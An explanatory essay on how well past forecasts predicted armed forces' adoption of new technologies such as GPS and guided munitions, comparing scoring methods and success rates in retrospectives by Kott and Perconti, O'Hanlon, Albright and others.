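# How well past forecasts predicted the military adoption of new technologies

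## What counts as adopting a weapon, and how forecasts of it are scored

Military technology forecasting means predicting which weapons and equipment armed forces will have, in what numbers and by what date. Governments depend on it because weapons take so long to make. A major American programme commonly needs about twenty years to get from a concept to its first usable units, and the underlying science can take ten more (Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*). Over the past few decades, planners, legislators and scholars have predicted how fast armed forces would adopt guided bombs, drones, cyber weapons and weapons that choose their own targets. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked against what happened.

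A forecast such as "The army will have drones by 2020" is hard to check because it can mean that a drone flew in a test, that a ministry signed a contract, or that soldiers took drones on patrol every day. Adoption is the whole process by which an armed force buys a technology, issues it to units and uses it routinely. Fielding, one part of that process, is the delivery of a working system to the units meant to use it.

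### From prototype to routine use

Engineers rate the maturity of a technology on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs) from 1 to 9. At level 8 a finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in real missions. In the United States a large system then goes through a small first production run, trials under field conditions and a decision on full production. It reaches initial operational capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it, and full operational capability when all of them do. These definitions come from DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide by the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff. Each programme sets its own detailed criteria, so two programmes can both announce initial capability with very different amounts of equipment in the field.

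Militaries do not always field what they buy. The US Army has bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets for infantry since 2018, but they are going into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Counting headsets bought would show rapid adoption even though no units have been equipped with them.

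Fielding a weapon does not guarantee a new way of fighting either. Andrew Krepinevich, an analyst who had worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argued in The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer* (1994) that a military revolution needs new technology, systems that embody it, new operational concepts and new organisation. In 1940 the British and French had armoured forces roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, but the Germans had worked out how to combine tanks, aircraft and radios, and had built formations to do it. Krepinevich estimated that such transitions take from about fifteen years, for nuclear missiles, to about fifty, for the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains part of this variation with a theory, summarised by Lin-Greenberg (2024) in the MIT lecture *Emerging Technology + International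 Security*, that an innovation spreads more slowly the more money and reorganisation it requires. On this account, chemical weapons spread fast and aircraft carriers slowly.

The satellite navigation system GPS shows how many years can pass between the steps. The Pentagon approved its first phase in December 1973. By 1978, with four satellites in orbit, engineers were testing receivers on aircraft, ships, trucks and men with 25-pound backpacks, as Pace and colleagues (1995) recount in *The Global Positioning System*. The armed services saw little reason to pay for it, and the programme lost its whole budget for 1980 to 1982 until the Office of the Secretary of Defense restored it. The Army's portable set weighed 19 pounds and cost $55,000, and its design was about six years old when limited production began, according to an insider's account, GPS World's *Lost in the desert, they demanded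 GPS*. When the Gulf crisis began in 1990, the Army owned 500 demonstration receivers, as Dissinger (2008) notes in *GPS Goes to War*. The military hastily ordered more than 10,000 commercial sets. Tank crews who had seen no use for GPS demanded it after getting lost by more than ten miles in the desert.

Officials declared initial capability for GPS in December 1993, nearly three years after the Gulf War, and only for the civilian service. Full capability followed in 1995. The system worked about five years after approval, proved useful in a major war after seventeen, and was officially complete after about twenty-two. A forecast made in 1973 that American forces would "have" satellite navigation in fifteen years could therefore be early, late or roughly right, depending on which of these dates counts as adoption.

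### Documents that get treated as forecasts

A forecast is what its author expects to happen by a date, whereas a target is what an authority wants or orders to happen by a date. Both can be scored with the same arithmetic, but a missed target is not necessarily a wrong forecast, because nobody may have expected to meet it. Legislators sometimes write a target into law to push a reluctant service, as the US Congress did in 2000 for unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles, and an ambitious number suits that purpose even if the service gets only halfway.

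Service roadmaps, in which an army, navy or air force sets out what it intends to develop and buy, mix the two. The people who write them gain most directly from optimism. According to GAO, the Pentagon's budget process requires officials to secure long-range funding before they know whether a programme's technology, design and schedule are sound, and officials then measure success by money spent. An office that offered a realistic date would compete for funds with offices that offered earlier ones. The optimism persists after programmes are funded. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO criticised programmes that had postponed tests or production decisions without changing the promised delivery date.

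A defence review, such as the US Quadrennial Defense Review, is a government's periodic published account of threats, plans and force structure. Ministers have to defend the budget with it, which favours threats that the planned forces can meet and trends without dates. A net assessment is a long-range comparison of rival armed forces. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment for 42 years, called the method "intended to be diagnostic" (quoted in the LessWrong essay *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*). Krepinevich's 1992 assessment for that office started from an expectation that the next twenty years would bring major change in warfare. Marshall later explained, in a text on the website of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington, that its purpose was to show senior officials which management problems such a change would create. It is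 therefore fair to score the expectation as a forecast, but not the whole document. The office also had some incentive to expect major change, because its job was to study long-term change.

Threat estimates tend to be alarmist. An analyst who misses a rival's new weapon has to explain the failure, but few people ask about a predicted weapon that never appeared. A military service can also use a rival's programme to argue for its own. Acting on an estimate can also make it look wrong, because the rival may drop the predicted weapon if a country counters it in time.

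Scholars and think-tank writers publish predictions under their own names and gain attention from bold ones. Expert surveys spread responsibility over many people, who may overrate the field they work in but have less to gain from any single answer. Neither group is usually rewarded for being right. In a 2019 essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser looked for track records of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found that even the best-known exercises seemed to have had no follow-up by their authors or funders.

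### Five ways to score the same promise

Suppose that in 2010 an army announces a plan to equip its first battalion with uncrewed supply trucks in 2015 and to own 400 of them by the end of 2020, one third of its fleet of 1,200. But the first battalion gets its trucks in 2018. At the end of 2020 the army has 120 of them, and budget cuts have shrunk the whole fleet to 1,000. An outside analyst had forecast an 80% chance that the first battalion would be equipped by 2015, a 30% chance that the army would have 400 of the trucks by the end of 2020, and a 90% chance that it would have at least 100.

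| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss by the date | First battalion due 2015, equipped 2018 | Miss |
| Slip ratio | 8 years taken ÷ 5 years promised | 1.6 |
| Quantity delivered over quantity promised | 120 ÷ 400 | 0.30 |
| Share of the fleet | 120 ÷ 1,000, against 400 ÷ 1,200 | 12% against 33% |
| Brier score (the analyst) | (0.8² + 0.3² + 0.1²) ÷ 3 | 0.247 |

Hit or miss is the simplest and crudest measure, since a month's delay counts the same as a decade's. Some scorers therefore allow a margin. Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 method Kott and Perconti describe, counted a forecast as correct if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. The margin is eighteen months for the truck battalion, so the army still misses, and six years for a twenty-year forecast. The rule also counts a technology that arrives ten years early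 as a failure. That makes sense for testing a forecaster's timing, but less sense for a planner who only needed the technology to exist by the predicted year.

The slip ratio measures lateness, which people often confuse with duration. A programme that promised twelve years and took twelve has a slip ratio of 1. GAO reported in July 2026 that the largest US weapon programmes take over twelve years on average to deliver a first capability. The Army Times headline *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) presented that whole duration as a delay.

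Averages of this kind also leave out the worst cases. Of the 75 programmes GAO examined, 43 had reached initial capability, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 planned to reach it after an average of 149 months, which could still increase. The calculation excluded the remaining 15, which had no date or a classified one, including programmes whose schedules were being rewritten after long delays. A cancelled programme has no slip ratio, so quantity is a better measure. The US Navy planned 20 Constellation-class frigates but cut the class to two in November 2025, which gives a score of 0.1 if it finishes both.

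The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A perfect score is 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the truck analyst, at 0.247, did barely better than that, and nearly all of the analyst's score came from the 80% forecast. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

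This score can only be calculated from numerical probabilities, but most old military forecasts use only words such as "likely" or "possibly". It also makes people who answer easy questions look more skilled than they are. Muehlhauser suggests comparing the score with that of a naive method on the same questions, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line, but nobody recorded such a baseline for most past exercises.

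### What to divide by

The truck army promised one third and reached 12%, counting trucks. Suppose that uncrewed trucks are expensive and took 35% of its 2020 spending on trucks. Suppose also that they drive day and night and made 3,600 of that year's 9,000 supply runs, or 40%. A minister could correctly say that the army beat its goal, measured by spending or supply runs, while an auditor counting trucks could correctly say that it fell far short. The fleet cuts also raised the share of uncrewed trucks, because the same 120 would have been only 10% of the original 1,200.

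In real cases, too, the measured level of adoption depends on what is counted. In the Gulf War, each US Army manoeuvre company (such as a tank or mechanised infantry company, or an armoured cavalry unit) had at least one GPS receiver on average, according to Pace and colleagues. In VII Corps, one of the Army's two main formations there, 3,000 of 40,000 vehicles (7.5%) had one, by Dissinger's figures. Adoption was close to complete when counted by company but had hardly begun when counted by vehicle. The company figure is a better guide to whether units could find their way, since vehicles that move together can share a receiver, while the vehicle figure is a better guide to how much buying remained. A scorer should take the denominator from the forecaster's wording before looking at the results, and should give more than one answer where the wording leaves it open.

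The choice of step matters just as much. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, anywhere in the technologically developed world, the system had reached TRL 8, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They rejected fielding as the test because armed forces often wait for a real military need before they field anything, and they wanted to keep politics out of the measurement. Their test is reasonable for someone who manages research, but high scores on it are weak evidence of how quickly armed forces adopt technologies. GPS would have passed around 1980, when aircraft and special operations teams were starting to use it, yet a decade later VII Corps went to war with receivers in fewer than one vehicle in ten.

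### What a track record leaves out

All these measures start from the predictions that were made, so developments that the forecasts missed do not lower the scores. If a ministry names ten technologies that its forces will have in twenty years and eight arrive, it scores 80%. But if twenty important new technologies reached its forces in that time, it foresaw eight of them, or 40%. The second figure is rare because someone has to compile a list of the technologies that were adopted and defend a judgement about which were important, whereas the forecast itself supplies the list for the first figure.

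Scoring can miss underestimates of scale in the same way. The original GPS plan allotted a few thousand receivers to ground forces. By the end of the 1995 fiscal year, the Pentagon had bought more than 75,000 for all its services, as civilian demand drove prices down. A scorer who checked only the dates would record that the programme was late but miss that the planners had greatly underestimated how many receivers the military would buy.

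Vague forecasts are also hard to score. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1975 forecast that a relay satellite system would handle data at gigabit rates by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The second came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Scorers usually discard such statements, so the published success rate covers only the clearest forecasts. Some scorers also reword the forecasts they keep. Kott and Perconti changed statements of the form "X may be available if research goes well" to "X will be available", which gives a cautious forecaster full credit for a hit and full blame for a miss.

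Secrecy also reduces the number of forecasts that can be scored. Kott and Perconti left out technologies too sensitive to judge from open sources, and cyber weapons and electronic warfare are especially likely to be excluded for this reason. A weapon may have been in service for years before an outsider can mark a forecast of its adoption correct.

The last distortion comes from selective memory. Muehlhauser observes that people cite either a few predictions that seem prescient or a few famous blunders, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. These examples can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other predictions have been forgotten. To measure that rate, a scorer has to choose documents before knowing how their predictions turned out, then score every checkable statement in them, including the dull ones.

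## Forecasts from the 1990s for the year 2020, graded

For much of the 1990s, American defence writers argued over whether computers and guided weapons would soon revolutionise warfare, and several made forecasts for 2020. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory graded these forecasts in 2018 and found about three quarters of them correct. Also in 2018, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, graded the forecasts in his own 2000 book and gave himself an A-minus. Graders of other long-range technology forecasts have reported success rates between 14% and about 45%. Much of the difference between these results comes from how each grader defined success.

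### Eighty-one statements about 2020

Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. They dropped those that were vague about dates or technical details, including Krepinevich's 1992 assessment, which gave no date. Five sources remained: a 1996 magazine article, a CSBA report by Michael Vickers, O'Hanlon's book, the US Army's "Army After Next" project, and *The War in 2020*, a novel Ralph Peters wrote while he was an Army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements about ground warfare, leaving out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. O'Hanlon's book contributed to 33 of the statements and the novel to 12.

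Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience, marked the statements independently. Each marked only the statements in his or her own field, so each statement received between four and ten marks, for a total of 637. A mark of 0 meant not true at all, 0.5 half true and 1 entirely true, with steps in between. Where the marks disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing mark rather than the average, giving extra weight to the graders who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. Of the 81 statements, 71 received a final score of either 0 or 1.

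They reported the result in three ways. The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) scored at least 0.5 and counted as successes. Seven of those scored exactly 0.5, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 73%. Separately, 72 statements (89%) pointed to a field where research had advanced and still had funding. This last test is hard to fail, because a forecast can pass it even if the weapon has spent thirty years in the laboratory.

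The scores varied a great deal by subject:

| Category | Statements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Line-of-sight weapons | 9 | 0.50 |

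The 38 statements about information technologies scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about physical technologies scored 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 230 tries, or once in 30 if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure.

The line-of-sight statements scored lowest partly because four of the nine form two contradictory pairs. O'Hanlon predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, while Peters predicted that aircraft would carry both. At most two of these four statements could be right, so the nine could not have averaged much above 0.78. This has little effect on the wider comparison, because without the four statements the physical average would be between about 0.67 and 0.72, still well below 0.87.

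Some of the successful forecasts were very safe. O'Hanlon predicted that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield, and that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS, an American radar plane that had already flown in the Gulf War, would track enemy forces. Kott and Perconti calculated no baseline, so nobody knows what score a well-informed person would have got by assuming that existing projects would continue.

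### The unmanned tank

Kott and Perconti scored forecasts on whether a system existed somewhere at technology readiness level (TRL) 8, on sale or in experimental use, not on whether any army had fielded it. They reasoned that an army could put a TRL 8 technology into production if war came. The rush for GPS receivers in 1990 only partly supports this, because most of the Army's vehicles still went to war without one.

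One statement drawn from O'Hanlon's book is "A tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned". Of the eight people who graded it, six gave it 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0, so it almost certainly went into the average as a success. One mortar that fires without a crew, on sale in one country, is enough to make the statement true. But the US Army had no unmanned tank in service in 2020, even though Congress had set a goal for one third of its ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. A planner who read the score as a forecast of fielding would have been badly misled.

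Kott and Perconti also left out developments the forecasts missed. They describe this omission as a deeper limitation than any problem with the grading, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may first encounter it in an enemy's hands.

Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, put the accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". They concluded that long-term forecasts can inform NATO's decisions about military research. The evidence supports that use, but it is much weaker support for forecasts of what NATO's forces will own, which nobody has tested with these 81 statements.

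### O'Hanlon marks his own book

O'Hanlon wrote *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000) in reply to enthusiasts who argued that fields from rocketry to ground vehicles were starting to advance at a pace similar to that of computing power, which tended to double every 18 to 24 months (Moore's law). He assessed 29 technologies using basic physics, the engineering literature and conversations with experts at weapons laboratories. He rejected, for example, the hope that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, because by his account electromagnetic radiation rarely gets further than 200 metres through water and sonar was already a mature technology. He expected revolutionary change by 2020 in only two of the 29, computer hardware and software. He expected high change in eight and moderate change in the other 19.

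Eighteen years later, O'Hanlon rated each technology on the list again in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), using the same scale. "Moderate" means performance improved by a few percent, or a few tens of percent at most. "High" means it improved by roughly 50 to 100%. "Revolutionary" means forces can now do important things on the battlefield that they could not attempt before.

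| His forecast in 2000 | Number | Rated moderate in 2018 | Rated high in 2018 | Rated revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 24 | 2 | 3 |

He kept 19 of the 29 ratings (66%) and changed ten. He changed all eight "high" forecasts, lowering chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communications, laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons and biological weapons to moderate and raising robotics to revolutionary. He raised radar and missiles from moderate to high.

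A forecaster who had rated all 29 technologies "moderate" in 2000 would have matched 24 of the revised ratings (83%), more than O'Hanlon did.

That comparison is too harsh on O'Hanlon. The lazy forecaster, who answered "moderate" throughout, would have missed computers, which changed warfare more than most of the list put together. Score moderate, high and revolutionary as 0, 1 and 2. O'Hanlon's ten errors were all of one step, while the lazy forecaster makes two errors of one step (radar and missiles) and three of two steps (hardware, software and robotics). The lazy forecaster still has the lower total, 8 steps to O'Hanlon's 10. Squaring the errors first, as the Brier score does, gives large errors more weight and reverses the order, with O'Hanlon at 10 and the lazy forecaster at 14. An enthusiast who had answered "revolutionary" throughout would have matched only three of the 29 ratings.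 O'Hanlon was therefore right in 2000 that revolutionary change would not be broad, but he was much less successful at predicting which technologies would advance fastest.

O'Hanlon also assigned the revised ratings himself, and some fit his scale badly. He reports that infrared detectors have up to 100 times as many pixels as they had twenty years earlier, and that modern fighter engines may have twice the thrust of the previous generation's, but he kept both categories at moderate. A stricter reader would rate them higher, leaving both O'Hanlon and the lazy forecaster with fewer matches.

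O'Hanlon's test came closer to measuring fielding than Kott and Perconti's, since he asked which technologies would be deployable by 2020. This difference affected the grades that the two assessments gave, in the same year, to forecasts about radio-frequency and microwave weapons, which disable electronics with bursts of energy. O'Hanlon lowered their rating from high to moderate because they had progressed in the laboratory but could do little in the field. Kott and Perconti included three statements about weapons of this kind in their cyber and electronic warfare category. The whole category scored 0.94, so they must have graded those statements as almost entirely correct, with a combined loss of only about half a mark.

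O'Hanlon admits two failures of foresight. He expected fast progress in robotics but not a transformation. He also correctly forecast that computers would improve enormously, but did not foresee how vulnerable to cyberattack they would leave the forces that relied on them. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period, but it does not lower his score because his list of 29 technologies did not include it.

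He traces both failures to assessing technologies one by one, which hid how large the combined effect would be when small, cheap processors improved aircraft, satellites and even mortar shells. The outcome also depended on how military organisations used the results. After the attacks of September 2001, American forces urgently needed armed drones and used them inventively, but they were careless with computers and built weak points into their own equipment. Even a forecaster in 2000 who understood robotics perfectly would also have needed to foresee the wars that would create the demand for it.

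### Two older sets of forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to mark each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45% received an average mark of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate.

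Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this as a forecast that 90 to 95 of the 100 would come true. The same book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which Kahn and Wiener gave odds of up to five to one, or about 83%. Muehlhauser argues that they must therefore have thought the items on the main list more than 83% likely. On that reading they were hugely overconfident, although he concedes that the book is unclear about how far it was meant to predict anything.

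Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, including defence. A cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles was among the four worst-rated items. Albright argues that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend. Forecasters of physical weapons had fewer such trends to extend. Kott and Perconti's gap between information and physical technologies fits this explanation and suggests that the pattern has held for more than fifty years.

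The closest military parallel to the 2020 forecasts is the National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992), a study for the US Army that looked 10 to 15 years ahead in eight fields, with a separate section on research trends over about 30 years. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, interviewed the Army's senior scientists about what had become of 104 topics. The overall grade was C. Their full lists contain 106 entries, with neural networks on two of them:

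- 28 forecasts were about right, such as those on biosensors and computer speed
- 6 underestimated progress, such as those on computer memory
- 27 overestimated it, such as those on automatic target recognition and combining data from several sensors
- 23 were wrong, among them a forecast that the Army would make replacement parts and even computer chips on the battlefield
- 22 developments were missing from the forecasts altogether

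The last list, of missed developments, is the most valuable because hardly any other grader has counted them. It includes the World Wide Web, wireless communication, handheld GPS receivers, small drones, robots that deal with roadside bombs, and information security. Robotics and computer security, the two failures O'Hanlon admitted, are both on it. Some entries are debatable, since the 1992 study did discuss small drones and GPS in separate volumes on weapon systems, which the graders had not set out to review. The Air Force's own forecast, finished in 1995, anticipated the internet, wireless networks and handheld GPS. Web browsers were already in public use by then, so a forecast that was apparently impossible in 1992 was fairly easy three years later.

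A forecast's grade also depends on when it is graded. In 2008 the interviewees reported that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, had not taken hold in the Army, and the graders listed them as both overestimated and wrong. Neural networks are the basis of nearly all modern AI. The electromagnetic gun, which fires shells with electric current, was also listed as overestimated, and that grade has held up. The Army's engineers then said an artillery version might reach units by 2025 if demonstrations succeeded, but the US Army has none in service.

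The 2008 graders partly blamed the study's organisation. The study took about four years, during which some fields advanced, and a committee member with strong views could skew a forecast. In *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009) gave more weight to the kind of problem O'Hanlon raised. They traced the armour of the Abrams tank to separate advances in processing depleted uranium, composite materials, welding and the shape of the tank, and recommended that future studies forecast combinations of technologies. They conceded that such combinations are much easier to find in hindsight than to predict.

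### Why the success rates differ so much

| Graders | Forecast period | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 1990s to 2020 | The system exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% (81% and 89% on looser tests) |
| O'Hanlon | 2000 to 2020 | His rating of the pace of change still stands | 66% |
| Albright | 1967 to 2000 | Eight experts rate it "Okay" or better on average | About 45% |
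| Lyons and colleagues | 1992 to 2008 | Progress was about as forecast | 26% of all entries |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The event happens close to the forecast year | 14% |

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) has the lowest figure because it used the strictest test of timing, which allowed each predicted year a margin of 30% of the forecast's time span. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of the longer ones. The drop in accuracy is larger than it looks, because longer forecasts had more room for error, while a three-year forecast had only about eleven months on either side.

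Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020, so they would have accepted an arrival in 1997 but not in 2021. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, Fye and colleagues would have accepted an arrival between about 2013 and 2027. A forecast of something nearly finished in 1996 would therefore pass under Kott and Perconti's rule but would probably fail under Fye and colleagues' rule. The two studies also cover different periods, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

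Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts drawing on experts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, whereas forecasts extending measured trends were better at predicting when. This helps to reconcile the figures, because the 1990s forecasts of 2020 were mostly expert judgements, and Kott and Perconti tested them mainly on whether something would happen. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. But weapon programmes usually run late, which suggests that the delays come more from buying and fielding than from general optimism about technology.

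The STAR 21 lists show how much a score can depend on the definition of success. The 28 forecasts that were about right make up 26% of the 106 entries. Leaving out the missed developments, as Kott and Perconti did, raises the share to 28 of 84, or 33%. Adding the six technologies that progressed faster than forecast, which would pass a test of whether the technology exists, raises it to 40%. Adding the 27 that progressed more slowly, because those forecasts still pointed research in a useful direction, raises it to 61 of 84, or 73%. The last step is generous, because the 27 include an electro-thermal-chemical gun that the Army had dropped from its plans. But it is roughly similar to Kott and Perconti's loosest test, and it turns a grade of C into a result that resembles theirs.

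The score for the 1967 list also depends on how strictly it is graded. Andy Hines, who directs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, judged that 49% of the 100 forecasts had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% were close. A lenient grader could count both groups and report 74%, while Albright's panel put the figure at about 45%.

Subject matter accounts for some of the remaining difference. A list of only sensors and networks would have scored about 0.87 by Kott and Perconti's rule, and one of only guns, vehicles and armour about 0.65. This gap is large, but much smaller than the one between 14% and 76%, so the choice of subjects cannot explain most of the difference. Who did the grading may also have mattered. Army scientists marked both STAR 21 and the forecasts for 2020 and reached very different verdicts, so institutional loyalty alone does not produce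 high marks. O'Hanlon marked his own forecasts, and nobody has independently repeated his exercise.

The lower figures are the most relevant to forecasting adoption. Buying and fielding a technology take time after it exists, so a forecast that a system will exist by 2020 must come true at least as often as a forecast that units will have it by then. Kott and Perconti's 76% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the same writers would have predicted fielding.

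### O'Hanlon's next twenty years

O'Hanlon used the exercise to make a second forecast, for 2020 to 2040. He thought the new period might be "somewhat more revolutionary than the last two" decades. Computers were still improving rapidly, which favoured robotics and artificial intelligence and made cyber attacks more dangerous. China and Russia also now had the money to compete with Western armed forces. He expected lasers to pass more important milestones after 2020 than before, and saw signs that reusable rockets might at last make reaching orbit cheaper.

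As of 2026, the general forecast looks right in direction. Both sides in Ukraine use small drones in enormous numbers, AI has advanced very quickly, and SpaceX routinely reuses its rocket boosters, though lasers have entered service only in small numbers. But the forecast sets no thresholds, and almost any outcome short of stagnation would fit the phrase "might be somewhat more revolutionary." His ratings of individual technologies are a better basis for a later check. His record on the first list suggests being most suspicious of the "high" ratings, which were wrong all eight times, while "revolutionary" was right both times.

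## Precision-guided munitions

Precision-guided munitions are bombs, shells and missiles that steer themselves to their targets. They make a good test of adoption forecasts because air forces record how many they use. American crews first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968. Guided weapons made up about 7% of the bombs dropped on Iraq in the 1991 air campaign and about 70% in the 2003 war.

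### From the automated battlefield to Joint Vision 2020

In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff and former commander in Vietnam, described a future battlefield on which sensors and computers would find the enemy, and aircraft and artillery would destroy it. He said the Army was "no more than 10 years" away from this if science and industry cooperated. The speech, reprinted as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, grew out of frustration in Vietnam, where American units had plenty of firepower but often could not find the enemy.

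Soviet officers developed a similar idea in the 1970s, partly because American research alarmed them. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Assault Breaker, a project to find Soviet tank columns far behind the front and hit them with self-guiding weapons. Soviet theorists called such a combination of sensors, automated command and long-range weapons a reconnaissance-strike complex. The best-known of these theorists was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff. The phrase "revolution in military affairs" dates to at least 1974, when the CIA translated a Soviet book with those words in its title, according to *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* (1995) credits Ogarkov with inventing it in 1982.

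American intelligence agencies read the Soviet writings closely and made the opposite forecast. Their analysts expected new technology to improve individual weapons gradually in the 1980s, and thought that no combination of the new systems would revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future. They were right about the 1980s, as no army fought with anything like a reconnaissance-strike complex until 1991.

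Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment agreed with the Soviet theorists. Krepinevich concluded in July 1992 that a revolution was under way and that armed forces were roughly where they had been with tanks and aircraft in the early 1920s. Kott and Perconti treated his assessment as undated, but the text, published as Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), is loosely dated. He thought the change "could run another one or two decades", or until sometime between 2002 and 2012. By 1995 the office's hypothesis had a longer and wider time frame. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted a version covering the next twenty to fifty years, which could not be conclusively proved wrong before 2045.

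In 2000 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff published Joint Vision 2020, which was more a goal than a forecast and set no quantities. The chiefs wanted a force that could defeat any adversary and control any situation, which they called "full spectrum dominance". One of the means was "precision engagement", meaning finding a target, striking it, checking the result and striking again if necessary.

| Forecast | The weapons | Speed | Spread to rivals | Effects on war |
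|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westmoreland, 1969 | Forces find and target the enemy almost instantly, and the first shot nearly always kills | 10 years | None given | Fewer troops needed to pin the enemy down; fewer layers of supply units |
| Soviet theorists, late 1970s and 1980s | Conventional weapons approach the destructive power of nuclear ones | No date; lasers and robots follow in a second stage | The Soviet Union urgently needs its own | Whole countries become the battlefield, and conventional strikes can win a war |
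| Krepinevich, 1992 | Forces become up to ten times as capable, or more | One or two more decades | France, Russia and China may compete fully within 20 years | Attackers hit a country's vital points without first beating its army |
| Joint Vision 2020, 2000 | Precise strikes in every kind of operation | By 2020 | Rivals have access to much of the same technology | American forces dominate any opponent |

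### The guided share, 1991 to 2011

Krepinevich described the trend in his 2003 review, *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (*Issues in Science and Technology*). The Libya figure comes from NATO.

| Campaign | Guided share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 7% | Bombs dropped in the air campaign |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | About 30% | Weapons dropped |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | About 60% | Weapons dropped |
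| Iraq, 2003 | 70% | Weapons dropped |
| Libya, 2011 | 100% | Munitions from aircraft under NATO command |

The US air command's own tally for 2003 was 19,948 guided munitions out of 29,199, or 68%.

Watts (2007), a former head of one of the Air Force's Gulf War survey teams, gives the most careful account of what such figures include. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* defines a guided munition as one that can correct its aim after release by homing on a target or a set point. Its data series covers strikes by American aircraft and ships, including cruise missiles and missiles that home on radars, but leaves out air-to-air missiles, air defence and everything fired by ground forces. Leaving out ground forces matters most for 1991, when they and their helicopters fired about 6,000 guided anti-tank missiles and American aircraft dropped 9,243 laser-guided bombs. Ground forces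 and their helicopters fired only about 560 guided anti-tank missiles in 2003, so a count that included these missiles would show a smaller rise. Watts considered the 1991 data the most reliable and the 1999 data the least.

The guided share of bombs dropped is also a poor measure of the damage guided weapons did. They caused most of the visible destruction that Watts's team could identify in the 1991 target files, even though they were about one in fourteen of the bombs dropped. The shift to guided weapons would have seemed barely under way judged by bomb counts, but already made judged by what destroyed Iraq's hardened aircraft shelters.

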